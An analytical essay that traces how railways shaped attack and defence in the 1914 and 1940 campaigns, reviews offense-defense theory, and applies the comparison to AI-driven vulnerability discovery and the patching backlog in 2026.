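In September 1914 Joffre had brought IV Corps from Verdun to Paris in about four days. The Russians would have needed at least two weeks to do the same. The defender's advantage depended on bringing reserves from another sector before the attacker destroyed the troops already there, and at Gorlice the Russians could not do this.

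### France concentrates on time again

The French government merged the private railway companies into a single national one, the SNCF, at the start of 1938. By 1939, engineers had also widened more of the line toward Lorraine to four tracks. The army tested its transport plan in September 1938, during the Munich crisis, by recalling some reservists.

The trains were no faster than in 1914. The French staff measured an average of 27.6 km/h on the six lateral lines it used for supply, slightly below the standard speed then. Tanks and petrol made the loads more complicated, and the army moved its fuel in converted wine wagons. Even so, France completed its concentration in a few days in September 1939. Lepage calls this good by the standards of 1914 but too slow for 1939, since Germany overran Poland in about three weeks.

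The French army was also less mobile in 1940 than in 1914. Lepage counts 21 fortress divisions behind the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the eastern frontier. These divisions had no transport of their own and could not manoeuvre. Stripping the fortresses for reserves, as Joffre had done in 1914, would have been much harder.

### From the Meuse to the Channel

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. Army Group B, with 29 divisions, invaded the Netherlands and northern Belgium. Army Group C, with 19, faced the Maginot Line. Between them, Army Group A had 45 divisions, including seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions. It advanced through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in southern Belgium and Luxembourg, toward a weakly held stretch of the Meuse.

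The first German tanks reached the Meuse at Sedan on the evening of 12 May. French commanders expected the Germans to wait several days for their heavy artillery, as the French army would have done. Instead, General Heinz Guderian's corps crossed the next afternoon, relying largely on bombers in place of the missing guns. On 20 May his leading troops reached Abbeville, near the Channel coast.

Abbeville is about 225 km from Sedan, so the Germans averaged just over 30 km a day for a week, not much faster than First Army's march through Belgium. This average understates how fast they could advance, because it includes two days spent enlarging the bridgehead at Sedan and several halts that nervous superiors ordered. On 20 May alone, Guderian's leading division covered about 80 km, a pace no infantry division could have kept up on foot.

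A French train was still much faster than a German tank column over a whole day. But on the assumptions used for the trench war, three divisions on a single line need 69 hours to get into position. In that time an attacker moving at 30 km a day advances nearly 90 km, compared with the 26 km the Germans covered in the first three days of their March 1918 offensive. French staff officers in 1940 therefore had to choose unloading stations far behind the front, and even those might be captured before the last train arrived.

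The French 2nd Armoured Division set out for Belgium on 14 May 1940 with its tanks on trains and its wheeled vehicles on the road, then received new orders. German columns drove between the two groups before they could meet. The tanks came off their trains at scattered stations, without most of their supplies, and the division never fought as a whole. Maunoury's army recovered from a similar start in 1914 only because the Germans were on foot.

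Another force did arrive by rail in time to fight. Trains delivered tanks to Colonel Charles de Gaulle, who attacked Montcornet, about 65 km west of Sedan, on 17 May. He reached the edge of the town but had little infantry or artillery to hold the ground, and withdrew the same day.

The Germans still needed supplies from the rear, but lorries made the distance manageable. A horse-drawn wagon covering 25 km a day would take 18 days to go from Sedan to Abbeville and back, while a lorry covering 200 km a day would take a little over two. Most of the German army still marched, and it relied mainly on horses for supplies, according to 1914-1918-online. The infantry fell far behind, which left the armoured divisions in a long, thin corridor with exposed sides. A strong attack from the north and south might have cut the corridor.

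### Reserves in the wrong place

The French did not have the troops for such an attack where they needed them. General Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, expected the main German attack in central Belgium and sent his best mobile divisions there, along with most of the British army. He also sent the seven divisions of the French Seventh Army along the coast to Breda in the Netherlands. This army had been in reserve around Reims, about 80 km from Sedan. At Breda it was more than 200 km from Sedan, on the far side of the German advance.

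Winston Churchill wrote that when he flew to Paris on 16 May and asked where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin answered that there was none. France had uncommitted divisions, but many were behind the Maginot Line or already travelling in small groups toward the breach.

The Allies could not easily correct the mistake by rail, because the armies in Belgium were fighting Army Group B and had to disengage before they could move. On 20 May the Germans also took Amiens, the railway junction that Foch had insisted on holding in 1918. This cut the main rail routes between Paris and the northern armies, and many of the troops who escaped had to leave by sea from Dunkirk.

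General Maxime Weygand, who replaced Gamelin, used the railways to help form a new line along the Somme and the Aisne. But by the time the Germans attacked it on 5 June, he had only about 65 divisions left to face more than 100 German ones. His troops fought well for several days but had very few reserves behind them. The Germans entered Paris on 14 June, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

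### Trains under air attack

Artillery could reach only the stretch of railway nearest the front, but by 1940 aircraft could attack the stations where reserves boarded their trains, far behind the fighting.

Between the wars, French staff officers had opposed electrifying the northern and eastern railways because bombs could easily disable the equipment, and they had worried that four-track lines would make good targets. Yet the military commission that oversaw the railways included no air force officer until February 1939.

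Bombers could slow a rail movement without hitting a train. Fearing German aircraft, the French moved many of their reserves toward the Meuse only at night. Mid-May nights have about eight hours of darkness, enough for 16 trains to leave on a line that can dispatch one every half hour. A division that fills 30 trains then needs two nights, and its last train leaves about 31 hours after the first, compared with about 15 if trains run day and night. A train that cannot finish its journey before dawn also has to wait until evening.

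German aircraft attacked the railways heavily from the middle of May, and Lepage treats air supremacy as a factor that earlier transport planners had not had to consider. He does not show that bombing paralysed the network, and some of his evidence suggests it did not. The tanks reached de Gaulle, and on 31 May Weygand issued an order praising the railwaymen. Bombing probably delayed the French by hours or days they could not spare, but the delay would have mattered less against an enemy advancing at the pace of 1918.

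### How much was technology?

Later historians of the defeat have mostly put more weight on how the two sides used their forces than on the German tanks and dive-bombers that many early accounts credited. Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995), points out that France alone had more tanks in the campaign than Germany, and that many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. He attributes the German victory to the initiative of commanders such as Guderian, who often ignored orders to slow down, and to the slowness of French headquarters.

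Robert Doughty's *The Breaking Point* (1990) also stresses command. The French army had trained for methodical battles in which headquarters controlled each step, and it could not react quickly enough at Sedan. Marc Bloch, a historian who served as a fuel supply officer in the campaign, had similarly complained in *Strange Defeat*, written in 1940, that French generals could not think fast enough for the new war.

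Ernest May, in *Strange Victory* (2000), explains the French defeat mainly by intelligence. German planners studied how the French were likely to react and counted on a slow response. French commanders received reports of long columns in the Ardennes but still expected the main attack elsewhere. Lepage blames weak governments, outdated strategy and low arms production, and repeats the common criticism that the army scattered its tanks among the infantry.

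Frieser's comparison is a strong argument against attributing the German victory to better equipment. Motor transport could have helped France too, since the Seventh Army's motorized troops could have driven from Reims to Sedan within a day or two, without waiting for trains. A different French deployment might well have stopped Guderian with the tanks and aircraft each side already had.

But command and intelligence mattered so much partly because technology had left less time to correct a mistake. Joffre also misjudged the German attack in August 1914, but he had almost two weeks to move troops to the other end of his front while Kluck's men walked toward Paris. Gamelin had about a week from the crossing of the Meuse before the Germans cut his armies in two. By 1940 a small part of the German army could drive beyond its railhead instead of walking, and the French had too few reserves in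 its path to make it wait for the rest.

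## Whether railways were an offensive or a defensive technology

Railways helped Prussia invade Austria in 1866 and helped France hold the Marne in 1914, but could not save France in 1940. Political scientists have drawn on this record in offense-defense theory, which holds that some inventions make attack easier and others make defense easier, and that war becomes more likely when attack is easy or when leaders believe it is. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) counts Robert Jervis's article on the subject among the most influential of the previous 25 years in international relations. Jervis argued that states compete more fiercely for security when attack is easy and effective, because each has more to fear from its neighbors and its own precautions alarm them.

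### The verdict depends on the measure

Scholars roughly agree on what the offense-defense balance is but measure it in different ways. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) suggests measuring it by how likely a determined aggressor is to conquer a state with comparable resources, or by how large a resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. For the military balance alone, he lists other measures, including each side's losses when one force attacks another of equal cost. He also points out that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so "offense dominant" only means that conquest is easier than usual. Jervis separately asked whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces it already has.

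On that last measure, railways look like an offensive technology. By 1914 the German network could run about 720 military trains a day, so a French staff that began a day late would have been hundreds of trains behind. When armies marched to war, a day's delay put them only a day's march behind. Prussia's lead over Austria in 1866 was much longer than a day.

But a head start helps only if extra men at the frontier lead to victory. In Van Evera's example, a surprise move turns a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. This decides the war if attackers need only 1.5 to 1 to win, but changes very little if they need 3 to 1. In 1914 railways increased the head start, but machine guns and artillery made it less useful.

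Comparing losses gives a different picture again. The Russians lost almost four times as many men as the attackers in the Gorlice offensive, while the two sides lost about the same number in the German offensive of March 1918. Neither ratio looks bad for the attacker, yet the 1918 offensive failed and Gorlice did not end the war. Many of the losses also came in the first days, before trains had delivered reserves from other sectors, so the ratios mostly reflect the effects of guns, trenches and shells rather than railways.

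Railways look defensive in 1914 and 1918 if the measure is the chance of conquest, because they brought up the troops who closed the gaps. But it is hard to decide what to compare this with. Without railways, Joffre would have had far fewer men outside Paris, but Germany also could not have invaded on the same scale, because it could not have gathered seven armies on its western frontier within a few weeks.

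### What the theorists say about railways

Jervis and George Quester helped to establish the usual rule in this literature in the late 1970s, which is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Railways increased mobility, so the rule implies that they were an offensive technology. Jervis, however, wrote that railway building changed the ability of states both to defend themselves and to attack others. Much depended on where the track lay. Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, argued in 1903 that Russia could not use its superior numbers against India as long as Afghanistan had few roads and no railways.

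Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann measure the offense-defense balance by how much an attacker must spend on forces for each unit the defender spends. They treat railways as an exception to the rule that mobility favors the attacker, because an invader cannot take his own network with him. Van Evera agrees that railways favored the defender. In his account, trenches, barbed wire and fast-firing small arms gave defenders the advantage at any point of attack, and railways let them reinforce that point faster than the invader could. He argues that invaders could not use the defender's lines because retreating armies destroyed them and gauges differed between states.

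The second reason applies to Russia but not to the Western Front, where German, Belgian and French trains ran on the same gauge. The main obstacles to the invaders there were wrecked bridges and blocked lines, which an army can repair or reopen given time.

Van Evera also has to explain why Prussia won so quickly in 1866 and 1870 if railways were already helping defenders. He points mainly to diplomacy. Britain had withdrawn from continental affairs, Russia had lost interest in keeping the western powers in balance, and Prussia could fight its enemies one at a time. He counts diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance, so in his terms the period favored aggressors even though some military factors favored attackers and others favored defenders.

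| Period | Military factors favored | Leaders thought they favored | Diplomacy favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1856–71 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Neither clearly | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Leaders disagreed | Attackers | High |

By Van Evera's own estimates, which combine military and diplomatic factors, war since 1789 has correlated weakly with the real balance between offense and defense and strongly with leaders' beliefs about it. His overall scores for reality and belief differ only in 1890–1918, so much of the case that mistaken beliefs make war more likely rests on the First World War.

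### Lieber's tests

Keir Lieber, the theory's most persistent critic, thinks it overstates the role of technology. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examines four developments since 1850: railways, the improvement of artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. Lieber asks whether each made attack or defense easier, and whether beliefs about this made war more or less likely. His book *War and the Engineers* (2008) covers the same cases at greater length.

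To make the theory testable, Lieber considers only equipment. If mobility favors attackers and firepower favors defenders, railways and tanks should have made attack easier, while modern guns and nuclear weapons should have made it harder. He leaves out doctrine and organization, according to a review of *War and the Engineers* in Strategic Studies Quarterly by Damon Coletta of the US Air Force Academy. Lieber defends this choice by arguing that equipment is easier to measure, and that powerful armies generally work out fairly soon how to make the best use of what they have.

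The predictions fit Lieber's cases poorly. He repeatedly finds that states could use new mobility for defense as well as offense, and that attackers found ways around new firepower. In his 2000 article he allows that technology can occasionally favor one side, but concludes that beliefs about the offense-defense balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

The history of railways supports him on the first point. Someone who knew only that railways could move a corps 300 km in two days could not have predicted that they would help the attacker at Königgrätz and the defender at the Marne.

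Coletta's main reply is that Lieber does not address Van Evera's theory as Van Evera states it, because Van Evera never separates technology from doctrine or geography. This matters for railways because a train runs equally well on either side of a frontier, and the defender gains from it because he holds the track on his side. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) argues more generally that whether a state can achieve its aims by attacking depends on the dominant military technology in its geographical setting.

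Lieber's assumption that powerful armies soon learn to use new equipment well is also open to doubt. Coletta cites Adam Stulberg and Michael Salomone's study of the German army between the world wars, which found that reorganizing around new weapons was long and difficult, and that some armies managed it sooner than others. France had a better rail network than Germany in 1870 but wasted much of it. Four decades passed before the two countries concentrated their armies on nearly equal terms, which is long enough for the side that learns first to win a war.

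Coletta adds that Lieber's preferred explanation, the balance of power between states, has the same measurement problem, since power also depends on skill and geography.

But a wider definition is hard to test. If the balance includes doctrine, geography and alliances, a theorist can explain almost any successful invasion afterward by saying that the balance must have favored the attacker. Lieber's narrow version can be tested, but it fails. It is more useful to say in advance under what conditions a particular technology should help the defender.

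### The cult of the offensive

If railways and modern weapons favored defenders by 1914, Europe's general staffs had misjudged them. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that this mistake was a principal cause of the war. He lists railways with repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire among the inventions that gave defenders a large and growing advantage, and shows that officers and politicians in one country after another insisted that attackers had the advantage. They paid little attention to recent wars that had shown the strength of the defense, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05.

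Some of their reasoning was poor. Foch, years before he commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the margin grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and only because Foch gave the attacker twice as many men. He also ignored the fact that the attackers are walking in the open while the defenders lie behind cover.

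Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular writer on war, had a better argument: the growth of armies favored the attacker, because a defender with more troops to move would take longer to respond. Sending off more trains does take longer, as the formula for a rail movement shows. But the attacker has to move more troops too, and must move them by road once they are past the railhead. Bernhardi accepted that the defense was stronger on the battlefield, but still believed that the offensive was far superior in war as a whole.

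Van Evera describes several ways the belief that conquest is easy can lead to war. Governments that hold it have more reason to expand and to mobilize before their rivals do. They also worry more about small changes in relative strength, since a rival who is slightly ahead might win outright. The growth of Russia's railways was one such change. Each additional military train Russia could run per day would leave Germany less time to defeat France before facing Russia, which could make war in 1914 look better than war in 1917.

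Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* explains this mistake by trained officers through the interests of the armies themselves. In his account of France, for example, offensive strategy protected the professional army by giving its officers an argument against politicians who wanted to rely more on reservists. Joffre argued similarly in 1913 that France needed a larger standing army because the outcome would be settled before reservists could mobilize.

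Fearon questions whether leaders who overrate attack become more willing to fight. He argues that when conquest is easy, the loser of a war risks losing everything, which ought to make governments more cautious. Van Evera concedes that the logic seems sound, but replies that there are very few historical examples of leaders who reasoned this way.

A more damaging objection concerns what German leaders believed. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues from newly available evidence that they provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In Lieber's account, they had no bold plan for a quick victory and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, the theory loses its most important example.

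Much of Van Evera's evidence is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from speeches, manuals and popular books. A general who tells his officers that attack always wins may be trying to encourage them rather than saying what he believes. But Van Evera also quotes the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, as expecting a "brief storm", which is hard to reconcile with Lieber's view that German leaders expected a long war.

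The two accounts disagree more about motives than about military planning. A government can expect a long war and still think it should begin with a fast attack. In 1914 Germany sent most of its army west and marched it toward Paris at a pace that makes little sense unless the staff hoped to beat France early, whatever it expected of the wider war. Lieber's objection therefore weakens the claim that a mistake about technology caused the war, but it does much less to show that German planners correctly judged how French railways would affect their advance.

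### When faster preparation helps the defender

The experience of railways suggests a more limited claim, which applies to any technology that lets both sides get ready faster. Such a technology strengthens the defense if four conditions hold:

1. The gain in speed depends on fixed infrastructure that the defender controls.
2. The defender detects the attack in time to use it.
3. The infrastructure survives the attack.
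4. The attacker slows down once he has gone past his own network.

The reason is easiest to see as a race. Let *w* be the time between the start of the attack and the defender's order to move, *T* the time his reserves then need to get into position, *D* the distance the attacker must cover to break through, and *u* his speed. The defender wins the race if

*w* + *T* < *D*/*u*

Railways made *T* much smaller and, beyond the railhead, left *u* almost unchanged. A technology that speeds up both sides equally can instead favor the attacker. In the earlier example from the trench war, a reserve division needed 39 hours to arrive, including 6 hours before it received its orders. An attacker advancing 6 km a day needs 40 hours to cross 10 km of defenses, so the division arrives just in time. If both sides moved twice as fast but the 6-hour delay stayed the same, the attacker would need 20 hours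 and the division 22.5, so the division would arrive too late.

So equal improvements favor the attacker unless the defender also finds out about an attack and decides faster. The defender benefits only by gaining more speed than the attacker, and each of the four conditions can be questioned on whether the defender does.

An attacker has railways too, and he chooses when to use them. At Gorlice and Verdun, the attackers massed guns and divisions by rail before the defenders had reserves in place. The defender's advantage begins only when the attacker advances beyond his own railways, so it may never matter if a battle near the frontier decides the war. The attacker can also use captured track, but repairing it takes time. That delay was enough to save France in 1914 but not Russia in 1915.

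Railways give the defender less warning of an attack, because the attacker can gather his forces in days instead of weeks. Warning also helps only if the commander acts on it, which the Russian Third Army's commander failed to do at Gorlice. A good rail network partly offsets these problems, because a defender who can move troops quickly does not have to guess the enemy's target in advance and can hold some reserves back until the attack has begun.

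Railways help a defender only if they survive attack, and the enemy can find a junction on an ordinary map. The more the defender relies on that junction, the more the attacker gains by destroying it at the outset, which may tempt him to strike first. Bombers made such attacks much easier in 1940 than they had been in 1914. Dense networks are harder to disable because trains can take another route, though detours take longer and reduce capacity.

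The attacker's slow pace was probably the condition that helped France most in 1914, but it is also the least secure, because the defender's railways could not guarantee that the invader would have to walk. Once the Germans could drive, the French had far less time to use trains that ran about as fast as before. An attacker can also avoid a long advance on foot by fighting near his own railheads, as the Germans did in the opening battles of 1870.

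The argument also depends on the defender having reserves to send. Gamelin had sent his best reserves into Belgium and the Netherlands, and better French railways would not have made up for that.

### When both sides invest more

The balance between offense and defense can also shift when both sides do more of the same thing. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study this with contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into a chance of winning. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when total investment is small and the defender when it is large. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this may help in understanding uses of AI that scale up existing capabilities.

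For an invasion, the idea is that a small army cannot guard a long frontier. As two small armies grow, the attacker becomes strong enough to exploit gaps in the line before the defender has enough men to fill them. Once the defender can cover the whole line, the attacker has no gaps to exploit, even if both armies keep growing. Van Evera makes the same point about the First World War: once armies are large enough to cover an entire frontier, the attacker cannot go around them.

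Railways helped European armies put more men on each kilometre of front. In 1866 Prussia had about 400 men for each kilometre of its 300-mile (480 km) frontier with its enemies. In March 1918 each side had about one division for every 4 km of front, or 2,500 men per kilometre even if a division had only 10,000. The comparison is rough, but it shows how the same technology could help an invader in one war and later feed enough men to hold a front without gaps.

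A simplified version of the software case shows the pattern in numbers. Suppose a program has four flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them separately with equal effort. Each finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender repairs every flaw he finds, and the attacker gets in if he finds at least one that the defender has missed. For a single flaw, the chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*), so for all four the attacker's chance of success is

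1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]⁴

If each side finds half the flaws on average, there is a 25% chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it. The chance that this happens with none of the four flaws is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so the attacker gets in about 68% of the time.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 31% |
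| 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 4% |

At first, more searching mainly gives the attacker flaws to use, but past the halfway point it mainly leaves him with fewer, because the defender has usually found the same ones.

In practice, the advantage can shift to the defender very late. If the program has 100 flaws instead of four, the attacker is almost certain to get in when each side finds 90% of them, and still has a 63% chance when each finds 99%. The example also favors the defender by assuming that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it.

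## AI in computer security: finding flaws and repairing them

In a 2017 book chapter, *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, the historian Francis Gavin compared the railways of 1914 with cyber weapons, the tools states use to break into or disable each other's computers. He focused mainly on the weeks before a war. In the usual account of July 1914, every government had a reason to mobilize before its rivals, and nobody could easily stop or redirect the trains once mobilization began, so diplomats ran out of time. Gavin thinks cyber weapons could put similar pressure on governments, because an attack may take effect very quickly and leave the other side's commanders unable to see what is happening.

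He finds several similarities. Railways mattered in war because they delivered soldiers and guns, and he likewise expects cyber attacks, which cannot occupy a country, to matter most in support of ordinary forces. Both technologies developed in civilian life, which makes it hard to tell peaceful uses from military ones. Both also tied countries more closely together and shortened the time leaders had to think.

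Gavin sees mobilization as the biggest difference between railways and cyber technology. A foreign spy could count the tracks leading to a frontier and watch the troop trains, but cyber strength consists mostly of software and skilled people, which a state can hide. Nobody could attack anonymously by rail, whereas the source of a cyber attack may never be found. Cyber attackers can also change their methods as they go, and they can be criminals as well as states. Gavin calls the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit" and leaves open whether cyber technology favors attack or defense. He also warns that historians now doubt whether mobilization timetables forced Europe into war, so the railway half of the comparison is uncertain too.

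These doubts seem justified, but they mostly concern the race to concentrate first. Gavin does not discuss how railways helped defenders once the fighting started, by bringing reserves to a gap before the attacker could get through. AI has created a similar race in computer security. Attackers look for flaws in software, and defenders try to find and repair the same flaws before anyone uses them.

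### Defenders can inspect their own code

An army could plan movements on its own railways years in advance. Software developers have a similar advantage because they have the source code, the test systems and the right to change both. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, worked with Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, to search Firefox for flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly serious, equal to almost a fifth of the highly serious flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

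On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, AI models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

The defender gains most by finding a flaw before releasing the software, because then no user has to install a fix. Google's AI found such a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in 2024. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July 2025 it found another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, and that the developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. An organization can also repair its own systems quickly, since it does not have to persuade anyone else to do it. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000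 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), although the count gives little indication of how serious they were.

But attackers can search for flaws too. Much of the world's software is open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse the code. An attacker can study an open-source program from the day it is published, using an AI model much like the one its developers use, and the developers have no way of knowing. In 1914, by contrast, the Germans had to capture and repair French track before they could run trains on it.

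### From finding a flaw to patching it

Once someone finds a flaw, a defender has to confirm that it is real, write a patch (a software change that removes the flaw), test it and release it. The patch protects a system only once somebody installs it. An attacker does not need anyone's approval and can keep trying after many failures.

Anthropic's search of open-source software shows where the defender's work slows down. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. The figures that Anthropic (2026) gives for 2 November are:

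| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The people who maintain each program are often volunteers. They had patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the process, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without that review.

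Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower number. He reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The count comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who argues that Glasswing is overwhelming maintainers with findings of little value. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 are part of the 629. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched whenever the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws, and that neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and repair in their own software.

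So 629 is probably the better measure, but it is growing slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known patches as of 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. The number of unpatched flaws rose from roughly 1,500 to 4,460. At three a day, maintainers would need about four years to patch them, even if Anthropic stopped looking for more.

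This makes the maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic added more than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after 8 September, so many maintainers had probably had their reports for less than two months. Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no security flaw and another six described minor ones. Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers would not bother to fix. One project is too small a sample to show how often the reports are wrong, but every false report takes up a maintainer's time.

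In 1866 contractors sent bread to the Prussian frontier faster than anyone could unload it, and much of it rotted there. Some software maintainers have a similar problem with reports of flaws. In the spring they asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches, according to a passage from the company's May update that longform.social reposted.

Leaving flaws unrepaired has become riskier because somebody else may find them. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to about 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the same flaws first. If other defenders can find these flaws, attackers probably can too.

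Anthropic has therefore shortened the time it gives maintainers to repair a flaw before it publishes it. The limit has been 90 days, but for flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027 it will be 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit assumed that repairs would be made at human speed and that anyone else was unlikely to find the same flaw. For systems that cannot meet the new deadline, including critical infrastructure that is hard to update, Anthropic says it will agree a schedule with the supplier. The shorter deadline should speed up developers who are able to work faster, but where they cannot, publication could reveal an unrepaired flaw to attackers.

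### AI that writes patches

AI can also help with the repairs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find flaws in real open-source programs, prove that the flaws were real and patch them without human help. The organizers planted flaws for the final, and by DARPA's count the systems found 54 of them and patched 43.

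That is about 80%, compared with 12% in Anthropic's count, but the two figures measure different things. The competition's scoring system could check a patch at once, whereas a maintainer has to decide whether it fits the rest of the program and may have hundreds of other reports waiting. The gap suggests that writing the code is no longer the slowest part of many repairs.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams, each with one AI agent to attack and one to defend, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams received identical computers with the same flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. The defending agent had full control of its team's computer, while the attacking agent started with only the network address of the other team's computer.

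| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that defenders patched flaws significantly more often than attackers broke in. But 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw failed to keep their services fully available, often because the agent had changed settings unrelated to the flaw. Under the two stricter definitions of success, they found no significant difference between attack and defense.

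They take this as evidence against the common view that AI naturally favors attackers. It is fairly weak evidence that the two sides are equal, because 46 results are too few to rule out an advantage of more than 20 percentage points for attackers or more than 10 for defenders. The measures are also not equivalent. A team could patch one flaw and still lose its machine through another, and a team whose opponent never found a way in could count as successful without having stopped anyone. The AI agents also sometimes needed human guidance, and both sides can now use far stronger models.

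The contest also left out the delay in installing patches. Each team had a single machine, so a patch protected it immediately. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that real organizations take much longer and suggest adding such delays to future tests.

### Installation as the last march

Troops travelled quickly by train, but loading the train and marching from the station were slow. A patch can likewise cross the internet in seconds and then wait months to be installed. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, study what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The share that install them that quickly may well be lower.

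Two attacks in 2017 exploited flaws that already had patches. Microsoft released a patch about two months before WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and cost more than $4 billion. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, learned of a flaw in a web component in March and patched most of its systems within days. It missed one old application, and attackers broke in through it in May and stole the records of about 148 million people. The company did not notice until the end of July. An earlier audit had found that Equifax had no complete list of its software.

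Many organizations with similar habits have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will remove this protection by making each extra attack cheaper, letting less skilled people carry one out and making the culprits harder to identify. AI can also help attackers work out how to use a flaw once a patch or public notice has revealed it, which puts anyone who delays installing the patch in greater danger. Much of this was a forecast when they wrote it, but events in 2026 have supported the claim that attacks would become cheaper.

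A simple example shows why installation time matters. Suppose an attacker and a developer find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 40 days to turn it into a working attack. The developer needs 20 days to write and test a patch, and a customer takes another 14 days to install it. The customer is safe after 34 days, six days before the attack is ready. If AI makes the attacker and the developer ten times as fast but the customer still takes 14 days to install the patch, the attack is ready after 4 days and the customer is safe only after 16. A customer who could install the patch in one day would be safe after 3.

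Installation also affects what happens when both sides search harder. In the earlier example of a program with four flaws, the defender came out ahead once both sides found most of them, but only because every flaw he found was immediately useless to the attacker. Suppose instead that a flaw the defender has found is actually repaired on the target system in time with probability *r*. If each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, the attacker's chance of getting in becomes

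1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *rp*)]⁴

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All repairs in place (*r* = 100%) | 90% in place | 50% in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 72% | 85% |
| 90% | 31% | 53% | 93% |
| 99% | 4% | 37% | 94% |

If *r*, the share of repairs in place, is 50% or less, the attacker's chance keeps rising however thoroughly both sides search. If *r* is higher, more searching starts to help the defender only after *p* passes 1/(2*r*). A browser that updates itself may have an *r* close to 100%, while a hospital machine that nobody dares to restart may have an *r* close to zero. The same AI model could therefore make the browser safer and the hospital machine less safe.

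### What attackers did in 2026

By 9 November 2026, the public register of software flaws had gained 93,450 entries that year, and VulnCheck traced 442 of them to Anthropic. Attackers are known to have used only two of those 442. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number is reassuring, but it covers flaws that a defender found first, and many attacks never become known.

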